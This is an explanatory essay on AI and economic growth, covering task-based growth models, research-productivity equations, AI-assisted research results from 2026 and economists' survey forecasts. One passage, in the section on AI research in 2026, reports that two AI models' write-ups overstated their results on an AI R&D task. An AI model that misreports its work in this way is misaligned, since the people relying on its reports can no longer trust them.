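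Investment in AI is far higher in GATE than in reality. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everyone's benefit and knows in advance how AI will develop, chooses how much to spend. In the default simulation, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho compare this with OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment. In the same simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider "extremely unlikely".

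Three additions to Epoch AI's model are meant to make it more realistic: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The first two together reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than has actually been spent. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, advises readers to use it for qualitative insights, not precise predictions.

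Some of GATE's other simplifications favour rapid growth. It assumes that digital workers can eventually do physical jobs without robots. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that the model ignores regulation, law and social resistance. A commenter on the piece points out that GATE has only one consumer good. In a real economy, people with cheap software and cheap cars might spend most of their money on things that AI had barely improved, so the Baumol effect could hold back growth through consumer spending as well as production. GATE also makes a simplification that works against rapid growth. It holds TFP constant, which leaves out the gains from new technology outside AI.

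RAND, an American research organisation, reached a lower figure in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), using a model that also allows AI to add workers. The paper compares two imagined futures. In "Tool World", AI only helps people. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers completely, and businesses can make more agents by buying more computers. Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 1,000 times for each future, using a different combination of assumptions every time.

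Those assumptions vary widely. An agent might do the work of one person or ten. Society might spend 0.3% of GDP a year on new computing hardware, roughly the share in 2025, or it might spend 10%. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power can run varies by a factor of 1,000. GDP grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World (median 4.6%), compared with 1.8% in a baseline without AI.

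By 2045, the average Agent World economy was 3.55 times as large as the average Tool World economy, but a few simulations with very fast growth pull up that average. An economy that grew by 5.8% a year for 20 years would be only about 2.1 times as large as one that grew by 2.0%, and at the median rate of 4.6% it would be about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of the simulations, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World because its agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

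The best predictor of Agent World's advantage was how many agents a given amount of computing power could run, though the share of GDP spent on computing also mattered a great deal. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and reliably work for people's benefit, and that displaced workers cause no political or economic disruption. The model has no explicit limit on electricity, although its range for the number of agents loosely allows for such constraints.

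### The assumptions side by side

| Source | Share of work AI does | Saving or productivity | Substitution | Investment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | About 5% within ten years | Implied saving of about 13% | Has little effect on gains this small | No AI investment boom in the TFP figure | TFP at most 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 30% by 2030 | Cost of each task falls by 55% | σ = 0.5 between tasks | 56% more capital by 2030 | GDP 32% higher by 2030 |
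| Sytsma, Agent World | No fixed limit | An agent does the work of 1 to 10 people | Agents can fully replace people | 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year on computing | Average growth of 5.8% a year to 2045 |
| GATE, default simulation | Rises towards 100% | Depends on computing power | σ of about 0.61 between tasks | 24% of world output on AI at first | Growth above 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks |

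Acemoglu differs from Korinek and colleagues mainly over how much work AI will do and how much it will save. GATE and Sytsma both allow AI to replace people completely, and differ more over how fast investors will pay for the computers. The assumptions about investment are the easiest to check against current data. The share of work that AI does is harder to measure, because a company that uses AI may use it for only a few tasks.

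How well AI substitutes for people also matters within a single task. In GATE, an AI can do exactly what a person would have done. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that a contract review by AI and one by a person are imperfect substitutes, with the same σ of 0.5 that applies between different tasks. The reviews that people still do can therefore hold back output, even when AI does the others very cheaply. The gains could be larger if customers readily accepted AI's work in place of a person's.

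### When automation keeps growth high

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1 and people must still do some of the tasks, automating a fixed share of work speeds up growth for only a few years, until output reaches a new level. Growth stays high only while the automated share keeps rising or the automated tasks keep getting cheaper.

For example, suppose AI did all the cognitive work in the model of Korinek and colleagues for free, and everyone moved to the physical tasks that make up the other 37.6% of labour's tasks. Once businesses had added all the capital they wanted, output per worker would be about seven times as high as before. That is half the fourteenfold increase since 1820. If the rise took 20 years, output per worker would grow by about 10% a year. Growth would then fall back, because people would still have to do all the physical work.

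Growth can stay high if AI lets capital replace labour well enough to drive growth alone, which is the definition of transformative AI that Trammell and Korinek use. This requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be above 1. It is probably 1 or less at present.

The simplest case is one in which machines can do everything people can:

Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each machine and each worker produces. If output can serve as new machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.5, society invests 30% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by:

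0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10% a year

Output eventually grows at the same rate, even if nobody invents anything. If inventors double A to 1, growth rises to 25% a year. If A keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating. Labour's share of income falls towards zero in all these cases, although wages could rise or fall.

Growth could speed up even if machines replaced people only in building other machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without help, but people still help to produce consumer goods and earn a constant share of that sector's income. If capital has a weight of one-third in consumer goods and the stock of machines grows by 10% a year, consumption grows by about 3.3% a year. They regard this as a special case because it requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly 1 in the production of consumer goods.

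Limited natural resources could end growth even after full automation. If every extra machine needed a fixed amount of land or metal, output would stop rising once those ran out. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

They consider it more plausible that machines can partly make up for scarce land. Their example of 20% growth from TFP growth of 1% a year depends on this assumption. Each additional machine still adds a little less than the one before, so without TFP growth, a fully automated economy would become much richer and then stop growing.

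## Could AI speed up science enough to change growth?

Even a fully automated economy could run short of land or metal, and it would then stop growing unless technology kept improving. Technology improves through new ideas, and every factory in the world can use a better way of making robots at the same time, while each robot can work in only one factory at a time. Faster science could therefore change growth for longer than a larger stock of machines could.

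US income per person has risen 18- to 20-fold since 1870. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) credits this mostly to new ways of doing things. In 1850, traveling from Illinois to California took five or six months by covered wagon. It now takes less than five hours by jet, and adding more wagons could not have made the trip that fast.

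### Karnofsky's idea of automated science

In 2021 Karnofsky coined the term Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, for AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he argued that PASTA could transform the world without being AGI.

He did not expect one company to build it in a single project. Developers might train some AIs to write papers and others to design manufacturing processes or criticise blueprints. "Judge" AIs could score papers for originality and errors, and those scores could help train the AIs that write them. "Manager" AIs could assign the work. Together, these AIs might eventually cover every step that used to need a person.

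PASTA is close to the research test in Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI, but it is defined only by what the AI can do, so people could recognise it before the resulting technology had changed history.

Karnofsky expected explosive progress because AI systems would produce ideas for making more and better AI, and those new systems would produce still more ideas. Computers already help researchers, but people still have to do some steps of the research, and the number of people grows slowly.

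The loop doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. New ideas might become harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply.

### The idea equation

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one, which leaves out a constant that sets the units:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, such as TFP.
- R is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
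- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
- β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

If λ is 1 and β is 3, each doubling of technology multiplies the research effort needed to sustain a given growth rate by eight, because 2³ = 8. Research effort has to grow by 3% a year just to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

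A β of 3 is close to the best-known estimate for the US economy. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that TFP grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity (the growth obtained from a given amount of research) fell by about 5% a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a β of a little over 3 (3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published version). According to the working paper, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

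The working paper also has estimates for particular fields. The last column below shows how far, based on these estimates, ten times the research would eventually raise technology if λ is 1. The ranges reflect different ways of counting crop research.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Long-run effect of ten times the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 2.0 times |
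| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 100,000 times |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| Wheat yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |

Computer chips are an odd case. Keeping up the usual pace of improvement now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which sounds like a field running out of ideas. But chips improved by about 35% a year over that time, so the extra researchers achieved far more than they would have elsewhere. (The figure of 100,000 is only what the equation implies, and physical limits would presumably intervene long before then.)

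### Ten times as much research

Suppose research effort is growing by 3% a year, so technology grows by 1%. AI then multiplies research effort by ten overnight, after which it goes back to growing by 3% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, this is what happens:

| Years after the jump | Growth of technology (% a year) | Technology compared with no jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | The same |
| 1 | 7.9 | 1.08 times |
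| 5 | 4.4 | 1.31 times |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.49 times |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.72 times |
| 50 | 1.3 | 2.00 times |
| Long run | 1.0 | 2.15 times |

The extra growth from a tenfold jump in research effort fades because the easier ideas are found first. Technology ends up 2.15 times (the cube root of 10) as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but then grows no faster than before. Businesses would also add machines to use the better technology. If labour's share of income is 60%, output per worker would end up about 3.6 times as high. Matching the fourteenfold rise in output per person since 1820 would take about a 116-fold jump in research effort.

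In this case, TFP growth would stay at or above three times its normal rate for ten years. The AI would meet Brynjolfsson and colleagues' productivity threshold for transformative AI only if ten years counts as "sustained".

The estimates behind this example are uncertain because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, data on past growth give only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5 and β were 1.5, the long-run gain would be the same, but growth would start at 3.2% instead of 10%. λ and β could even both be close to zero. In that case, extra researchers would hardly help at any time, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the last one, and even a vast number of AI researchers would soon reach a limit on how much they could help.

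AI might also get better results than people have. As research expanded, laboratories probably had to hire less able researchers, which would make ideas look harder to find than they are. An AI developer could avoid this drop in ability by running many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that corrects for the drop and raises λ/β from about 1/3 to 3/5. At 3/5, ten times the research would raise technology about fourfold. AI could also combine more ideas at once than a person can.

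Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* rejects the usual reading of the data and suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Bloom and colleagues mention a related possibility, that established firms do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. If explanations like these are right, AI could find ideas more easily than a β of 3 implies, but companies might not use them.

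### When progress pays for more research

The tenfold jump happens only once. If AI does the research, however, R can keep rising as technology improves.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research on AI software. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so doubling A also doubles R. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β.

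With λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling of A gives twice as much research on problems that are eight times as hard, so growth falls to a quarter of its previous rate. With β = 0.5, the problems become only 1.4 times as hard, so growth speeds up and each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took a year, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 3.4 years, a result mathematicians call a singularity. No real process could complete infinitely many doublings, so the equation must stop holding at some point, though perhaps only after enormous progress.

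The evidence suggests that software could be on the explosive side. According to estimates cited by Trammell and Korinek, the computing power needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which implies a λ/β above 1 for software. But those researchers also had growing supplies of chips and data, which AI researchers might need too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a million AI researchers working at once may not achieve what a smaller team could over many years.

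Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025) gives judgment-based estimates of the chance that each of three feedback loops could by itself keep AI progress accelerating. The estimates are about 50% for AI improving AI software, 65% for AI improving chip technology, and 80% for AI expanding chip production.

Growth could be fast even without an explosion. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software became as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. If AI did all research and the number of virtual researchers kept growing at that pace, technology could still grow by roughly 30% a year with a β of 3.

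It couldn't go on for long, because part of the increase in computing power comes from higher spending. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP. It could grow a lot, but if it doubled every ten months, it would exceed GDP within five years. Growth would then depend on whether better technology could pay for more research.

### The condition for explosive growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out when it could. In their model, better technology raises output, some of the output becomes new machines and computers, and these do more research. Growth accelerates if:

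ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here α (alpha) is capital's weight in producing ordinary goods and ξ (xi) is its weight in research. The formula divides by 1 − α because machines help produce more machines, so better technology eventually raises the capital stock by more than its direct effect on output.

Suppose β is 3 and AI does all the research, so that ξ is 1. If α is 0.4, roughly its present value, the left side is only 1.7 and growth doesn't explode. For growth to explode, α would have to exceed two-thirds, or five-sixths if capital had a weight of only a half in research.

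So automating science may not be enough unless AI also takes over much ordinary work. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion, but add that faster research could lead sooner to machines that automate everything else. The condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labour, and would be harder to meet if bottlenecks were stronger.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a network of research fields, in which progress in one field helps research in others. Suppose λ/β is 0.6 for both software and chips, and improvements in either multiply the number of AI researchers. Their combined strength is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so together they could sustain an explosion that neither could sustain alone.

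The full condition for explosive growth is that this technological feedback and the economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research, together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses this in terms of money, saying that growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output.

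In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. With so little automation elsewhere, the result depends heavily on rapid progress in software, where the estimates are favourable but uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that the condition still needs to be measured with economic feedback included, and that nobody has measured the returns to research away from steady growth. The usual estimates of β come from decades in which research grew by a few per cent a year, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of tenfold growth.

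Companies might also have less reason to invest in faster research than these models assume. An inventor profits only until somebody invents something better. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this period of profit would shrink towards zero if discoveries kept accelerating, so investors would hold back long before it got that short. In one of these models, automating part of research slows growth. Publicly funded research would not depend on those profits.

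### Experiments, approval and adoption

All these loops depend on more AI producing more research. Benjamin Jones doubts that it always does, because a research project consists of many tasks and the slow ones hold up the rest. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) uses the same kind of task model that economists apply to ordinary work. In his main examples, he sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.5.

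With that value, there is a simple rule for the most that AI could do. If it made some tasks free and instantaneous, progress would speed up by:

1 / (share of research spending on all the other tasks)²

Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, progress would be 1/(2/3)², or 2.25, times as fast. But AI can't do the work of a microscope or a building. If it made only half of the non-labour inputs infinitely productive, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

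AI would make more difference by taking over people's work. The table shows the greatest possible speed-up. The middle column assumes that every machine, including laboratory equipment, becomes infinitely good, while the last assumes that half of non-labour spending stays as it is.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | If all machines become perfect | If half of non-labour inputs do not improve |
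| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 times | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 56 times | 11 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. To do that, AI would have to take over about 53% of human research tasks under the more generous assumption, or about 78% under the stricter one. In either case, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

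Even a tenfold speed-up would meet the test only at first. Jones expects that in most fields better AI will have a larger effect initially than in the long run, for the same reason that growth fades in the idea equation.

Jones's evidence for strong bottlenecks is partly statistical and partly historical. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical elasticity of about 0.5, though they looked at how researchers combine with each other, not with machines. Computers now do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did five decades ago, while TFP has only about tripled. A statistics program can run a regression in seconds that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

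Agrawal and colleagues summarise the constraints as physical experimentation, regulatory approval and human adoption. A new drug faces all three. If a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to test and approve, AI that made discovery instant would cut the wait from twelve years to eight.

An eight-year delay wouldn't necessarily limit how many drugs arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all at once, ten times as many drugs would reach patients, starting eight years later. But hospitals would need ten times as many volunteers and trial staff, so testing capacity might become the limit. The delay also matters for near-term forecasts, and it fits Korinek and colleagues' finding that faster research adds little to growth by 2030.

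People also have to adopt new ideas before those ideas can affect growth. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the world has added a great many researchers in recent decades, and argues that new ideas will still meet barriers when people try to use them. Uneven progress across fields can also limit growth. If AI makes software and materials improve ten times as fast but construction and childcare barely change, the Baumol effect will keep overall growth from rising anywhere near tenfold. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", first within research and then in the economy.

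In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky named the possibility that AI could automate only 99% of what science needs as the weakest part of his argument. Under the task formula, that could still speed up research a hundredfold, even if research needed every task in fixed proportions, because all its resources could move to the last 1%. By the idea equation, technology would then be 4.6 times as advanced in the long run as it would otherwise be. However, this assumes that more money and people can speed up the last 1%, which isn't true of a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

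### Could AI remove the bottlenecks too?

One reply to Jones is that AI may learn to do the bottleneck tasks too. Better predictions could replace some experiments or help researchers avoid hopeless ones. Robots could operate laboratories day and night. AI could also check its own work, which Jones thinks may be critical because people would otherwise have to check it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI could change the methods of science as well as its speed, for instance by turning researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses. They also suggest that Jones's model might not fully capture this change.

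Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Jones's table also shows very large gains once few human tasks remain. Jones and Davidson's group disagree mainly about how fast the remaining share of human tasks will shrink. Part of that share may shrink slowly however capable AI becomes, because cells take time to grow and regulators answer to the public.

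In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones thinks automating intelligence could well accelerate growth, but that "weak links" will probably slow the process. Benjamin Jones calculates that even a rise in TFP growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would bring living standards to about 50 times today's level in 150 years. He calls AI that achieved this "economically meaningful" rather than transformative.

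### What AI did in research in 2026

If Benjamin Jones is right, AI should speed up research most in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work. He names pure mathematics and software design as examples. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. Its AI system found the proof on the third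 day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026).

These results show that AI can find proofs that mathematicians had tried and failed to find, and that computers can check them. Computer checking removes a serious bottleneck, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. People still chose the problems, and Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematics is also unusual in needing no laboratory or regulator, and drug research has no equivalent of Lean that can check whether a drug is safe.

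AI automated part of the search for rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, but doctors still have to give it to patients and wait for the results. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing in people. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Research on AI itself falls in between. It needs experiments, but they run on computers, and choosing them well can save a lot of computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. If experiments made up half the cost of a project,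 that saving would make progress about 45% faster in Jones's model. The models' efficiency had also doubled about every three months since December 2025, so experiments were quickly becoming less of a bottleneck.

The tasks in TasteVal gave models a problem to solve. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave them the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent methods.

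*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) had found a similar gap that July. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. By late 2026, AI could write code, run experiments and often choose them better than experts, but it was much less reliable at inventing a method or judging whether its own work had succeeded. The software loop needs AI to do those jobs too. Until it can, the number of AI researchers may double every ten months while a much smaller number of people still judge their results.

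## What do economists and forecasters expect?

Most economists expect AI to become far more capable by 2030, but they don't expect the US economy to grow much faster because of it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked four groups of people about both between October 2025 and February 2026:

- 69 economists, most of whom study AI, growth or technology
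- 52 "AI experts", who work for AI companies or research AI policy
- 38 "superforecasters", who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments
- 401 members of the US public

The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, so hasty answers are less of a worry than in the survey Karnofsky cited in 2016. Selection is a bigger worry, because only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished, and only two of the 69 economists came from the team's list of famous economists. Reweighting the economists by experience and continent barely changed the results, but it can't show whether people with unusual views about AI were more willing to spend a day on the survey.

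### Three levels of AI by 2030

Participants judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
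- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Household robots can fix the plumbing.

An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, so the rapid scenario would probably meet the labour test in Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI. That test requires AI that can do most jobs for about what employers pay people.

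In the table below, the probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians. "If rapid" means that the participants assumed the rapid scenario.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of slow scenario | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate scenario | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid scenario | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
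| US growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| US growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 80% range for 2045–2049, if rapid | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

(The paper's abstract gives about 4% for the rapid scenario because it combines economists with AI experts.)

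Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median comes near Davidson's threshold of 30% growth. Economists expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s in that scenario. That is about two and a half times the recent rate, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI is at least three times the historical average. The median economist expects slower economic growth in this scenario, in which machines surpass people at most work, than in the post-war boom, when the US economy grew by 4.06% a year (1951 to 1973), although the population grew faster then.

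The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is about a percentage point above other long-run forecasts, so it is not quite as cautious as it looks. Of nine government and private forecasts for 2025 to 2029, eight put growth between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s put it at 1.3% and 1.6%. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute roughly 10 million of the missing workers to AI.

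Forecasts within each group also varied considerably around the median. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts ran from 3.0% to 4.5%, while the middle half of AI experts' ran from 3.1% to 10%. One economist thought growth could be sustained at up to about 20%. A superforecaster gave a 40% chance of human extinction if anyone develops AGI, and so entered growth of −100% at the low end of the range.

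### Why do they expect so little extra growth?

Part of the puzzle comes from the survey's dates. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so AI could reach that level only after the forecast period had ended. The five-year average can also hide some of the expected acceleration. If the economy grew by 2% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 4.2% a year for the next three years to average 3.3% over the five years.

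The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are harder to explain, because businesses would have had about 15 years to use the technology. But the survey did not cover growth during those years. If AI doubled output during the 2030s and growth then returned to normal, neither forecast would show it. At least one economist seems to have had something like this in mind, writing that AI's effect on the level of output would mostly have occurred by 2050. Another expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's abilities by 2050 whatever happened by 2030, which would make the three scenarios similar by then.

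Karger and colleagues instead assume that growth changes steadily between the two periods. The US economy in 2050 would then be worth $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the economists' overall forecast.

The economists mostly gave other reasons. They most often mentioned slow diffusion, meaning that a technology takes decades to spread through the economy after its invention. One economist wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity.

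In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan applies the same idea to AI and expects its transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, distinguish between better AI methods, useful applications of those methods, and adoption by people and organisations. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but a hospital that wants to use it may have to retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so the term includes important technologies, and it includes unpredictable ones too. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later reply to critics, points out that AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted has not materialised.

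Measured productivity can lag even after businesses adopt a technology. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output drops to 95. The national accounts record the lost output but don't count the new way of working as an investment, so productivity appears to fall by 5%. If the redesign later raises output to 120, productivity appears to rise by 26%, although the true gain is 20%. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it climbs.

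Both explanations work well for the 2020s but are less convincing for the late 2040s, because the economists expect AI to have spread by then. In the rapid scenario, they estimate that generative AI will assist with 24% of US work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. The J-curve should also have turned upwards by the late 2040s, adding to measured growth, unless firms are still redesigning their work.

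Electricity may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Factories had to install new machines and rearrange their buildings, whereas a business can use AI over the internet. One economist in the survey expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because only the companies providing the computing power need much new infrastructure. AI in the rapid scenario could also do much of the reorganising, because it can run a company, and new firms managed by AI wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to adapt.

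That speed has limits, because an AI manager can't make a regulator approve a product sooner or persuade customers to accept an AI when they want to deal with a person. I think the case for slow diffusion is strong for the AI in the survey's slow scenario but much weaker for the AI in its rapid scenario.

The economists offered several other explanations, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, groups by theme:

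- **Other problems in the economy.** Ageing, trade wars, climate change and lower immigration may hold growth down. But most of these problems would exist in the slow scenario too, so they can't explain why growth in the late 2040s is only 1.5 percentage points higher in the rapid one (3.5% against 2.0%).
- **Shortages of energy, chips and data centres.** These could limit growth for several years, since power plants take a long time to build. They would have to last about two decades to explain the later forecasts.
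- **Disaster.** War, unrest or a loss of control over AI could shrink the economy. This is a reason for a wide range, and it could pull down a median too if a participant thought disaster likely enough.
- **History.** Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

What past growth suggests about future growth depends on the period one uses. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that growth of the world economy accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because extra output can fund more AI workers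 even if it no longer leads to more people.

A participant who looked only at recent decades would miss this possibility. The survey form prominently displayed recent growth figures, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have drawn participants' answers towards those figures.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Many people at AI companies expect much faster growth than the economists do. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several of their predictions. Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop takes that to mean growth of 100% a year, but an economy growing at only about 7% a year would double once in a decade.

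In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Cunningham (2025) compares published forecasts, including far smaller ones from other economists. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8. Cunningham concluded that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, the economists with low forecasts don't expect AI to get much better, and would raise their forecasts if they did.

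If so, anyone who predicts both AGI within a few years and ordinary growth for decades afterwards needs to explain what would hold growth down, such as the price of AI, a shortage of chips, slow adoption or work that AI still can't do. They also need to explain why that constraint would last, since ordinary growth is easy to believe for five years after AGI but much harder to believe for twenty.

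Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim and came to the opposite conclusion. They divided the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
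| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects was therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about its abilities. This is partly because most of these economists think better AI would add little to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. If rapid progress added one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap would change the overall forecast by only 0.13 percentage points. If rapid progress meant 20% growth, as some people at AI companies might expect, the same gap would change the forecast by more than 2 points.

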